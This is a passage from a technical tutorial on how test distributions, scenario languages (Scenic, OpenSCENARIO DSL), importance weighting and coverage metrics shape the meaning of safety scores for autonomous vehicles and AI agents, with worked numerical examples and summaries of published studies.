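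Libraries also set some of the probabilities. For their experiments, Fremont and colleagues wrote a library with 13 equally likely models of car, colours that followed real-world statistics, and weather in which rain was less common than sunshine. An author who writes only `Car` gets all of these probabilities by default. Scenic can also choose among whole scenarios by weight, for example 2 for a driver who runs a red light, 1 for a jaywalker and 1 for a parked car. If the road has no shoulder to park on, the interpreter removes the parked car from the options, and the probability of the red-light runner rises from a half to two thirds. An outsider therefore needs the library and the map as well as the program to know the test distribution.

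### Drawing the test cases

Scenic's sampler uses rejection. It runs the program, checks the requirements, and if any of them fails, discards the scene and starts again. This gives exactly the distribution $P$, but takes an average of $1/\pi(R)$ draws per accepted scene. The average is about 1.1 in the rain example. It rises to 500 if one draw in 500 meets the requirements, and if none can, the sampler runs forever.

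To save draws, the sampler first rules out positions that can't occur in any valid scene, a step Fremont and colleagues call pruning. For example, if a car must fit entirely on the road, its centre can't be right at the edge, so the sampler can exclude a strip along the edge. If a car has to reach a junction within ten seconds and can't exceed 12 metres per second, it has to start within 120 metres of the junction. Pruning doesn't change the distribution, because it removes only scenes the sampler would have rejected. In their experiments, all reasonable programs needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds, and pruning could reduce the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

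A program with behaviours outputs a starting scene and a policy, which is a rule that picks the other road users' actions at each step based on what has happened so far. The simulator and the system under test determine the rest of what happens. The program can also include requirements on the whole run, such as that the ego vehicle must enter a junction at some point, and the software discards runs that break them.

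This can hide failures. Suppose version A of the shuttle's software enters the junction in all 100 runs and collides in ten. Version B freezes before the junction in 40 runs and collides in six of the other 60. If the testing software discards the 40 runs and draws replacements, both versions have a collision rate of 10%, and the freezing never appears in the results. The two versions have then faced different test distributions, even though they were tested with the same program. Testers can avoid this by using requirements only for things they control, or they can at least publish how many runs they discarded and why.

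### The car-detector experiments

In the main demonstration of Scenic, now of historical interest, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images, on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained it on 4,000 images from very general programs with one to four cars, then varied the test conditions. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of actual cars that it found.

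| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, at noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, at midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, the network still found the cars but reported many more cars that weren't there. Time and weather changed together, so the results don't show how much of this was due to darkness and how much to rain. Two more test sets, rainy noon and dry midnight, could have separated the two effects.

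In another experiment, they trained the network on 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's cars drive at random. Its precision was 72.9% on similar images but only 62.8% on a set in which one car partly hid another. When they replaced 250 of the training images with images of overlapping cars from a short Scenic program, precision on the difficult set rose to 68.9%, and results on the original kind of image stayed the same. These figures are averages over eight training runs, and the six-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs without the new images, so its exact size is uncertain.

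They also used programs to find out why the network had labelled one car in an image as three. Each program kept most of the scene fixed, varied the rest and generated 150 images. Varying the background left precision at 50.5%, so the background wasn't the main cause. Varying the car's model and colour raised it to 80.3%. Further rounds suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera and seen at certain angles. Replacing a tenth of the training set with images of close cars raised precision on the general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead reduced precision to 78.7%.

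The detector is long out of date, but the method applies to other systems. Engineers can describe a failure in a program, then change one line at a time to find out which condition matters.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL and the missing probabilities

Carmakers and their suppliers have their own standard language, OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026. The language is for large-scale testing, where engineers state what should happen and software works out the details. A related standard, OpenSCENARIO XML, is for precise and predictable scenarios, often with exact trajectories.

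Its basic parts are actors, such as vehicles and pedestrians, and actions, such as driving. Here is the van again, in the notation of the standard:

```
scenario van_cuts_in:
    shuttle, van: vehicle

    do parallel(overlap: equal, duration: [5s..10s]):
        shuttle.drive() with:
            lane(1)
            speed([20kph..40kph])
        van.drive() with:
            lane(2, at: start)
            lane(1, at: end)
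            position(distance: [5m..20m], ahead_of: shuttle, at: end)
```

The indented lines after `with` are modifiers, which narrow an action. The first `drive` action keeps the shuttle in lane 1 at 20 to 40 km/h. The second moves the van from lane 2 to lane 1, where it ends 5 to 20 metres ahead of the shuttle. `parallel` combines the two actions, and `overlap: equal` makes them start and end together. An author can also use `serial` to put actions one after another, or `one_of` to offer alternatives. Constraints on the actors begin with `keep` and could, for instance, restrict the van to a certain vehicle category. Authors can put finished scenarios inside larger ones, so this cut-in might become one episode in a longer drive.

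ASAM's *Semantics* defines a program's meaning by which traces it accepts. A trace is the complete record of a run, including the state of every actor at every moment. A serial composition, for example, accepts a trace if the trace can be cut into consecutive pieces that match the actions in order. Acceptance means that the run is an example of the scenario, whether or not the shuttle passes the test. A run in which the shuttle hits the van can therefore be accepted, but a run in which the van never changes lane is rejected.

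A scenario program enforces only the constraints its author writes. In one of ASAM's examples, a car starts from rest and reaches 10 km/h at the end of a phase. In between, it may drive faster than that or roll backwards. Similarly, the van above could wander into lane 3 and back before it cuts in.

The program also contains no probabilities. It allows any gap from 5 to 20 metres, without making 6 metres more or less likely than 18. ASAM deliberately leaves the choice of runs to the software, and any method is valid as long as the program accepts the traces it produces. One user may need only a single run, another a representative variety, and a third the quickest way to reach a coverage target. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), version 2.2.0 still has no built-in distribution function for parameter values. Scenario writers can connect external functions instead, and ASAM's *Parameter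 distributions*, a non-binding annex, includes sample code that assigns weights of 30 to cars, 30 to trucks and 40 to motorcycles.

An OpenSCENARIO file normally specifies which runs are permitted but not how often each should occur. In a hypothetical example, the shuttle avoids the van 99% of the time when the gap is above 10 metres and 70% of the time when it is smaller. One tool draws gaps evenly between 5 and 20 metres, so a third of them are small, and the shuttle passes 89% of its tests. Another tool searches for difficult cases and makes 90% of the gaps small, and the same shuttle passes 73%. Both tools follow the standard and run the same file. A maker who published only the file and the score would therefore leave out how the tool chose the gaps, which an outsider needs to know to interpret the score.

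Because the file doesn't specify frequencies, a buyer such as the town could combine the maker's scenarios with its own figures for how closely vans cut in on its streets. But whoever reports a score has to publish the external functions, the sampling software with its version and settings, and the random seed that makes its draws repeatable. Publishing a complete list of the concrete test cases would be simpler and would also show what the sampler produced.

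### Scenarios joined to rules

Fremont and colleagues also let Scenic programs leave the probabilities of some values to an outside tool, which may change them during testing to make failures more likely. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample program that uses this feature. At a random four-way junction, the program leaves open the speed of an approaching car, between 7 and 10 metres per second, and the distance at which the ego vehicle brakes, between 10 and 20 metres. The notation is almost the same as for Scenic's ordinary ranges, with `VerifaiRange` in place of `Range`, but a reader can't infer from it that the values are evenly distributed.

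The *ScenicRules* benchmark combines such programs with explicit standards of success. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving objectives, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping to the centre of the lane, and ranked them because they often conflict. In one of their examples, a Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. If every broken rule carried the same penalty, the car would score no better for leaving its lane than for hitting the rider.

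An objective with $m$ objectives ranked below it has weight $2^m$, and a run's error is the sum of the weights of the objectives it violates. Violating one objective therefore adds more error than violating all the objectives ranked below it. In a small example with four objectives, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision alone gives an error of 8, while breaking the other three rules together gives 6.

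The choice of formula can still affect which drive scores better. For the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues normally count only the worst violation, but also offer a version that adds up all violations. A driver who once comes very close to a van scores worse under the first formula than one who is always slightly too close, but the second formula may reverse that ranking. An outsider therefore needs the rules as well as the scenario program.

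### Programs written by language models

Most people who know which situations matter, such as accident investigators or regulators, don't write Scenic. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to translate plain descriptions into programs.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, American crash data and a driving competition. Their system splits each description into the general settings, the road layout, the ego vehicle, the other road users and any restrictions. A language model then writes the code for each part in turn, given the code so far and similar examples. They compared the system with two earlier ones, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model in each.

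| System | Programs that ran | Average match to the description | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| NL2Scenic | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |

For the programs that ran, a human evaluator separately judged how well the road, traffic signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving and static objects, and the weather and light matched the description. The last column gives partial credit, so a program that gets the road and the weather right but the pedestrian wrong still earns most of its marks. The 58% in that column is therefore not the share of descriptions that led to a correct program. The objects include the other road users, who are usually the point of the test, and they were the weakest part of Chat2Scenic's programs, with a match of 58%, compared with 91% for the road and 96% for the weather and light.

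The share of the same model's programs that ran depended heavily on help from the surrounding system. When the model was given only the description, none ran. Information about Scenic's syntax in the prompt raised the share to 12%, and worked examples raised it to 47%. The best version reached 76%, but adding extracts from the official documentation lowered that to 57%. These figures are for one small model and its prompts, and newer models may well do better.

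NL2Scenic did far better in its developers' own tests. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 30 descriptions. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid code for 87% of them and code that produced a simulation for 70%. The descriptions came with existing Scenic scripts, many of them from the language's library, whereas Gao and colleagues drew theirs from regulations and accident data. The language models differed too, so the two success rates aren't comparable, but Gao and colleagues' harder descriptions probably explain part of the drop to 16%.

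Larger models did not always write valid code more often. In the open Qwen2.5-Coder family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), wrote valid code for 17% of the descriptions. The model with 3 billion parameters did so for 87%, and the one with 32 billion for 73%.

But valid code is a poor guide to whether a program describes the right situation. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a file containing only comments would count as valid. They asked 11 researchers to rate the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, with 52.8 out of 100, while the human reference programs scored 93.8. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had the highest rate of valid code in the comparison, 90%, but its simulations often left out important elements or added unrequested ones. The five models' combined ratings also fell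 from 337 of 500 points on easy descriptions to 120 on hard ones.

An engineer will notice when a program fails to run, but may not notice when it runs and leaves out the pedestrian. The test result then has the wrong label, and the error may well make the shuttle look safer than it is. The easiest protection is to generate a few dozen scenes from each program and have somebody who knows the original description watch them.

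## Choosing the distribution to sample from

A correct description of a situation doesn't specify how often to test it. Testers usually choose the test distribution in one of four ways, and the same percentage of failed tests means something different under each.

| How testers choose the tests | What the share of failed tests estimates |
|---|---|
| In proportion to expected use | The failure rate in use, if the estimate of use is right |
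| Uniformly over the domain | How much of the domain, as its authors divided it up, causes failures |
| By frequency of use times the cost of a failure | The share of the total cost at stake that the system loses |
| By searching for failures | No rate at all, although each failure shows that the system can fail |

### Matching expected use

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the operational profile, which represents how customers will use a system by listing its operations with a probability for each. Musa's example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a telephone service that forwards calls and faxes. Fax calls make up 17% of its operations, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases.

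Within an operation, however, Musa has testers choose among the possible kinds of input with equal probability, so the number of tests for each operation matches expected use but the mix of inputs may not. If the kinds were local, long-distance and international numbers, each would get about a third of the 85 tests, even if customers rarely forwarded a fax abroad.

Musa thinks the frequencies are usually easy to find, because the business side of a company often has them, and that even a profile with errors is far better than none. This is reasonable advice for deciding where to spend testing time, but it applies less well to forecasting. An error of 30 percentage points in the share of difficult refunds changed the airline agent's expected score by 16.5 points.

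A list of frequencies is also too simple for a system whose users react to what it has just done. *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) therefore models use as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Its example is a menu that people operate with the arrow keys and Enter. The effect of pressing Enter depends on where the cursor is and whether a project is open, so each combination of cursor position and project status is a state. Each random walk from start to exit produces a test case, and the test cases average about 20 inputs.

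An airline could model conversations with its agent in the same way. Suppose that whenever the agent quotes a fee, 70% of passengers accept, 10% give up and 20% ask about another flight, which leads to a new quote. The probability that a passenger asks about another flight at least three times is $0.2^3=0.008$, so a thousand random conversations would include about eight such passengers.

If passengers become more likely to give up after the second quote, the chain needs separate states for the first, second and later quotes, because its transition probabilities depend only on the current state. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, call this state-splitting and warn that it increases the number of states.

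### Uniform over the domain

When nobody knows how people will use a system, Poore and Trammell recommend giving every possible move out of a state the same probability, which they call "the mathematically neutral position". But the result depends on how finely the moves are divided. If refunds and booking changes are one move each, half of the tests are refunds. Splitting booking changes into separate moves for dates, seats and names reduces that share to a quarter.

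Numerical ranges can cause worse problems. A sampler that draws the shuttle's rainfall uniformly from 0 to 2.5 mm/h will almost never draw exactly zero, so practically every test is rainy. Because the ODD excludes speeds above 40 km/h in rain, the tests will almost never cover the 70 km/h the shuttle may reach on dry roads. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for rain would solve this, but somebody would have to choose its probability.

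Uniform sampling is still good for a first broad look at a system, since it doesn't undersample conditions just because they are rare in use.

### Weighted by severity

Poore and Trammell also want testers to give special attention to critical features that people seldom use, and Musa adjusts test frequencies for critical operations. Testers can do this precisely by sampling each situation with probability proportional to its frequency in use multiplied by the severity of a failure there.

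Suppose a botched booking change costs the airline 20 euros and a wrong refund decision costs 200. In a deployment with 60% simple changes and 40% difficult refunds, multiplying each share by its cost gives 12 and 80 euros, so 87% of the tests should be difficult refunds. The agent would fail about 53% of tests drawn in this mix, although it fails only 27% of requests in use. The 53% is the share of the money at stake that the agent loses. An average request has 92 euros at stake, so the expected loss is about 49 euros per request.

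This interpretation requires both factors, because if testers weight by cost alone, the share of failures no longer corresponds to an expected loss. The costs can also be much harder to agree on than here. For the shuttle, someone would have to decide how many scratched bumpers are as bad as one injured pedestrian.

### Searching for failures

In an adversarial search, software uses the results so far to choose a next test that seems likely to make the system fail. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, offers several methods for this. Fremont and colleagues describe one, cross-entropy optimisation, which starts from an ordinary distribution and gradually shifts it towards values that tend to cause failures.

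Suppose the shuttle fails only when a van cuts in very close on a wet road, which happens on one trip in 10,000. Random testing would need about 10,000 simulated trips to find one failure. A search for failures might find one after 200 runs, spend the next 800 on similar situations, and end with 700 failures in 1,000 runs. The shuttle still fails on one trip in 10,000. The 70% failure rate in testing depends on how quickly the search found the problem and when the tester stopped it, so stopping after 300 runs would have given a different rate.

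Counting distinct faults doesn't give a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents about 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

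It is less clear which approach leads to better software once developers have fixed the faults they found. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared the two mathematically and found cases where each was better. Searching for failures works well if testers guess correctly where the faults are, but it can waste effort on failures that almost never happen in use. Testing by expected use tends to find frequent failures first if the usage profile is accurate. It also provides an estimate of the software's reliability, which searching for failures doesn't normally do.

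### Correcting a score with weights

If testers know the probability with which they drew each test, they can correct for a mix that differs from deployment. Importance weighting gives every result the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s)}{P_{\text{test}}(s)}.$$

Suppose the airline ran 100 tests, and the agent succeeded at the same rates as before.

| Kind of request | Tests | Weight | Tests after weighting | Success rate | Weighted successes |
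|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple booking change | 90 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667 | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Refund with conflicting records | 10 | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **100** | | **73** |

The corrected score is 73%, the agent's expected score in deployment. But it is less precise than a score from 100 tests in the deployment mix, because ten refund tests now carry 40% of the result. A single extra pass among them would raise the score by four points. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

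$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{90\times 0.667^2+10\times 4^2}=50.$$

The airline's 100 tests therefore give about as much precision as 50 tests drawn from the deployment mix, and the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points instead of 9.

Large weights cause most of this loss, so testing a rare request too often reduces the effective sample size much less than testing a common one too seldom. If group bookings make up 0.1% of use and get 100 of 1,000 tests, each of those tests has a weight of 0.01, and the effective sample size is still about 900. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about one group booking. Zhao notes that testers can use the same method to estimate a failure rate from failure-seeking tests, by testing failure-prone cases often and then reducing their weight. This requires known probabilities, which may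 not be available when a language model picks the next test in a search.

The correction also assumes that the agent's performance on each kind of request is the same in the test and in deployment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its formula for deployment-weighted scores, where only the mix of conditions changes.

The deployment shares also need a source. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses operational profiles to calculate reliability, but weights its subject areas in proportion to the sizes of benchmark datasets. That is enough to demonstrate the method, but dataset sizes reflect how many questions somebody collected, not how often users ask about each subject. If the airline knows only that difficult refunds make up between 30% and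 50% of its requests, it can at least report a range, here 67.5% to 78.5%.

Weighting cannot correct for a type of request that was never tested, because the formula would divide by zero. Suppose the untested group rebookings make up 5% of the airline's requests, and the weighted score on the other 95% is 73%. The overall score could be anywhere from about 69%, if the agent fails every group request, to about 74%, if it passes them all. Software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to one will still print 73%, without indicating that group requests are missing.

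Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes labelling a comparison of agents "unsupported" when the target mix includes situations that some of the agents never faced. Huang also examined the 45 pairs formed by the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In 39 pairs the difference was too small or too uncertain to name a winner, so the question of weighting didn't arise. Five pairs had a stable winner, and the choice of weights mattered in the remaining one.

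For agents that are further apart, Huang calculates how much the mix must change before the lead disappears. The airline's first agent keeps its lead until the share of difficult refunds rises from 10% in the test to 25%.

### When no test fails

A test without any failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

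$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 passes and no failures, for example, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

A limit on the failure rate estimated from tests holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose an agent always fails on requests to change the name on a ticket, which make up 0.5% of the test mix. It has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, and the evaluator's limit of 1% is then correct for that mix. But if name changes make up 10% of another airline's requests, the agent will fail on at least 10% of that airline's requests.

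The tests must also be independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that read official hazard codes for chemicals from web pages. They gave each agent nine substances ten times each, and the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. The upper limit on its error rate would be 3.3% if the runs were independent, but 28% if the agent always gives the same answer for the same substance, because then there are only nine independent tests. They picked the substances ad hoc, so strictly speaking neither limit applies to chemicals in general.

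Developers can also invalidate the limit by repairing a system until it passes a particular set of tests. Poore and Trammell accept reusing a random test set after the software changes, but only if nobody made the changes specifically to pass those tests.

### From simulation to a test track

All of these calculations can be correct for a simulator but wrong for real driving. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to find test cases in simulation, then repeated some of them with a real car.

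In the scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program draws three values uniformly: the pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. A run is unsafe if the car's centre comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. VerifAI can steer sampling towards failures, but here it sampled from the program's fixed distribution, so the 2% estimates how often the simulated car gets too close under that distribution. It doesn't estimate the rate on real streets, where pedestrians' hesitation times presumably aren't spread evenly between one and three seconds.

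The researchers used plots of the results to choose seven cases to repeat at a test site in California. They completed 23 runs, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Apollo.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
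| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Scenarios that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, including one collision, and scenarios that passed in simulation stayed safe in 93.3% of theirs. This is good evidence that simulation can help choose which tests are worth running on a track. Track testing takes a lot of labor, as about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for the runs.

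The percentages are rough. The 62.5% comes from only two cases, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The researchers also avoided a group of unsafe cases in which the pedestrian started late, because these were hard to reproduce with the track equipment. Of the 23 runs, 6 (26%) were unsafe, but the researchers chose the mix by hand, so this isn't a failure rate for any natural population of situations.

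Results also varied between runs of the same case. In one case, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatch with simulation. GPS errors could change the car's starting position, the simulator could misrepresent the vehicle's movement or its sensor data, and Apollo ran on different hardware. A person also had to start the dummy at the end of a countdown.

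To allow for errors in the dummy's timing, the researchers fed the timings from several track runs back into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. The car's path also varied somewhat across the five runs of the same simulation, so part of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

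The recordings also suggested why the six runs were unsafe. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo typically alternated between yielding and trying to pass.

### Combining tests with stated assumptions

Engineers often have information about parts of a system that they could use alongside test results. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining the two. Engineers divide the system into components and write contracts for them, each made up of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a contract might state that if the car ahead is wide enough, the radar measures its distance to within a fixed error.

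The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. Simulations drawn from a Scenic program give a lower confidence limit on the probability that the contract holds. A mathematical proof verified by the proof checker Lean gives certainty within the model. Engineers can also assume that a contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, perhaps because a supplier guarantees it.

Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees accuracy for wide enough vehicles, and the laser's maker guarantees it in air free of rain and snow. If both of these readings are accurate, the median is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. They proved this in Lean. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the situations in their Scenic program,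 so they could simulate only the other 65%.

If the guarantees cover a share $q$ of situations and the system works with probability at least $p$ in the rest, the combined lower limit is

$$q+(1-q)\,p.$$

With $q=0.35$ and, say, $p=0.90$, this gives 93.5%. After eight hours of simulation, the full argument gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees, both at 99.8% confidence. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the guarantees covered 53% of situations and raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. This halves the maximum possible failure rate, roughly as expected if the same simulation time now covers twice as many situations.

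The share $q$ depends on the distribution defined by the Scenic program, which is as open to question as any other test distribution. In a snowy town where both sensor guarantees apply only 10% of the time, the same $p$ of 0.90 would give a combined limit of 91%. The results also concern simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulated and real systems to future work. In the braking example, even the sensors are simple models that add errors to the true distance.

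Assumptions can also limit the result. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. When several components all have to work, ScenicProver adds up their possible failure rates, so no amount of simulation could raise the braking system's final figure above 99%. ScenicProver prints the whole argument as a tree of tests, proofs and assumptions. A regulator who doubts the radar maker's guarantee can use the tree to find every conclusion that depends on it.

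## Coverage: measuring how much of the domain has been tested

Weighting can't repair a score when the tests leave out a kind of request altogether, as with the airline's group bookings. Before relying on an average, an outsider needs to know which conditions the tests reached at all. Coverage measures this. Someone lists obligations, each of them a condition or combination of conditions that at least one test must exercise, and counts how many the tests have satisfied:

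$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{obligations that at least one test satisfies}}{\text{obligations on the list}}.$$

If the airline lists five kinds of request and the evaluation includes four of them, coverage is 80%. It stays at 80% even if the evaluator adds a thousand tests of the same four kinds or the agent fails every test.

### From chip design to driving scenarios

Engineers who check chip designs and software have long measured coverage, and what they count depends on their concerns. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Functional coverage is the share of the required functions and situations that the tests have exercised. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) notes, citing Piziali's textbook on functional verification, that there is no single best definition of coverage. Functional coverage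 is more useful than code coverage for AI systems, because almost every input to a neural network runs the same lines of code.

De Gelder and colleagues also cite Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, who proposed in 2015 that a coverage measure for tests of autonomous robots should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by.

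OpenSCENARIO DSL brings functional coverage into driving tests. An engineer can attach goals to a scenario, as in this sample from ASAM's *Workflows for test engineers*:

```
extend cut_in_and_slow:
    cover(side)
    cover(car_kind)
```

Software then records which side the other car cut in from and what kind of car it was. Two sides and three kinds of car make five values, which three runs can cover. Covering every combination of side and kind would take six runs. The goals can be kept in a separate file, so a test track can have a shorter list than a simulator. Before testing, software can report goals that no permitted run could reach. Afterwards, it reports the goals not yet reached, and the engineer adds constraints that steer new runs towards them.

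According to ASAM, an engineer who completes the plan without any error is "done" with verification. How much assurance this gives depends on the plan, and three runs would be enough to complete the plan above.

### Counting bins and combinations

A quantity such as speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers divide its range into bins and count a bin as covered once a test falls inside it. Suppose a tester drives the shuttle at ten different speeds between 0 and 70 km/h. Those ten tests could cover 100% of the range if it is divided into seven bins of 10 km/h, but at most about 14% if it is divided into seventy bins of 1 km/h.

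Even when the tests cover every value of every attribute, they may miss combinations of values. These four tests of the shuttle do better than that:

| Test | Road | Weather | Pedestrian nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | main | dry | no |
| 2 | main | rain | yes |
| 3 | local | dry | yes |
| 4 | local | rain | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values, so the tests cover every pair. But they include only four of the eight full combinations. If the shuttle fails only when it meets a pedestrian on a local road in the rain, it will pass all four tests.

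Covering every pair of values is called pairwise or 2-way coverage. In general, t-way coverage counts the combinations of values that $t$ attributes can take together. With $k$ attributes of $v$ values each, the number of obligations is

$$\binom{k}{t}v^t.$$

For eight attributes with four values each, this gives:

| What the tests must cover | Obligations | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
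| Every single value | 32 | 4 |
| Every pair | 448 | at least 16 |
| Every triple | 3,584 | at least 64 |
| Every full combination | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Eight attributes with four values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 448 combinations. A single test covers 28 of these, one per pair, so covering all of them takes at least 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are slightly too few to cover all 448 pairs. If they did, no pair could occur twice, and each value would occur in exactly four tests. For each attribute, a test would then share its value with three other tests. These three would be different for every attribute, because two tests that agreed on two attributes would repeat a pair. With eight attributes, there would have to be 24 other tests, but there are only 15.

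Pairwise testing is efficient where one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. It also makes it easy to report a coverage figure that makes the testing look more thorough than it is. A set of 24 tests that covered 100% of the pairs could cover at most 37.5% of the triples and 0.04% of the full combinations. All three figures would be correct, so a coverage figure means little without the list of obligations used to calculate it.

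In an experiment with simulated driving, measured coverage depended heavily on which features were combined. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) proposes sorting recorded drives into classes with a tree of features, each defined by a logical formula. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) summarizes the results of applying this method to 113,767 stretches of driving. The data covered all 11 classes of road layout and traffic signs, and 41 of the 42 combinations of weather, traffic density and time of day. With all the features in the tree combined, the same data covered only 1,338 of 5,040 classes, or about 27%.

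Some of the 3,702 missing classes can't occur, so coverage may never reach 100%, however long the simulated cars drive. It is also hard to learn anything from a list of thousands of missing classes. Schallau and Naujokat therefore list the pairs of features that never occurred together, so an engineer can see more quickly what to test next.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers of machine-learning systems for complete and representative data sets in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD, so completeness concerns which conditions the tests include. It is representative if it was sampled independently and "according to the right distribution", which concerns how often each condition appears.

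A data set can be complete or representative without being both. The airline evaluation with 90% simple changes and 10% difficult refunds is complete for those two kinds of request, but it isn't representative of a deployment where the split is 60/40. A random sample of a thousand real requests is representative, but it will probably miss a kind of request that comes up once in 10,000.

Adding tests of rare conditions makes a test set more complete but less representative of how often those conditions occur in deployment. If testers record how they chose each test, they can correct for this by weighting the results to match deployment frequencies.

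EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't specify how complete the data must be. It separately asks for a performance evaluation covering "all pairs of ODD parameters". In the example with eight attributes, covering the whole ODD could mean 65,536 obligations, while covering all pairs could mean 448. One method EASA suggests is to divide the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each attribute, and count the data points in each box. It also says that assessing completeness takes expert judgement case by case. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act.

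### The VerticalCAS study

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) tried to turn EASA's requirement into a calculation. They take the strictest reading, in which tests have to reach every relevant combination of bins. Their example is VerticalCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. They treat its five inputs as the attributes of its ODD.

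| Attribute | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

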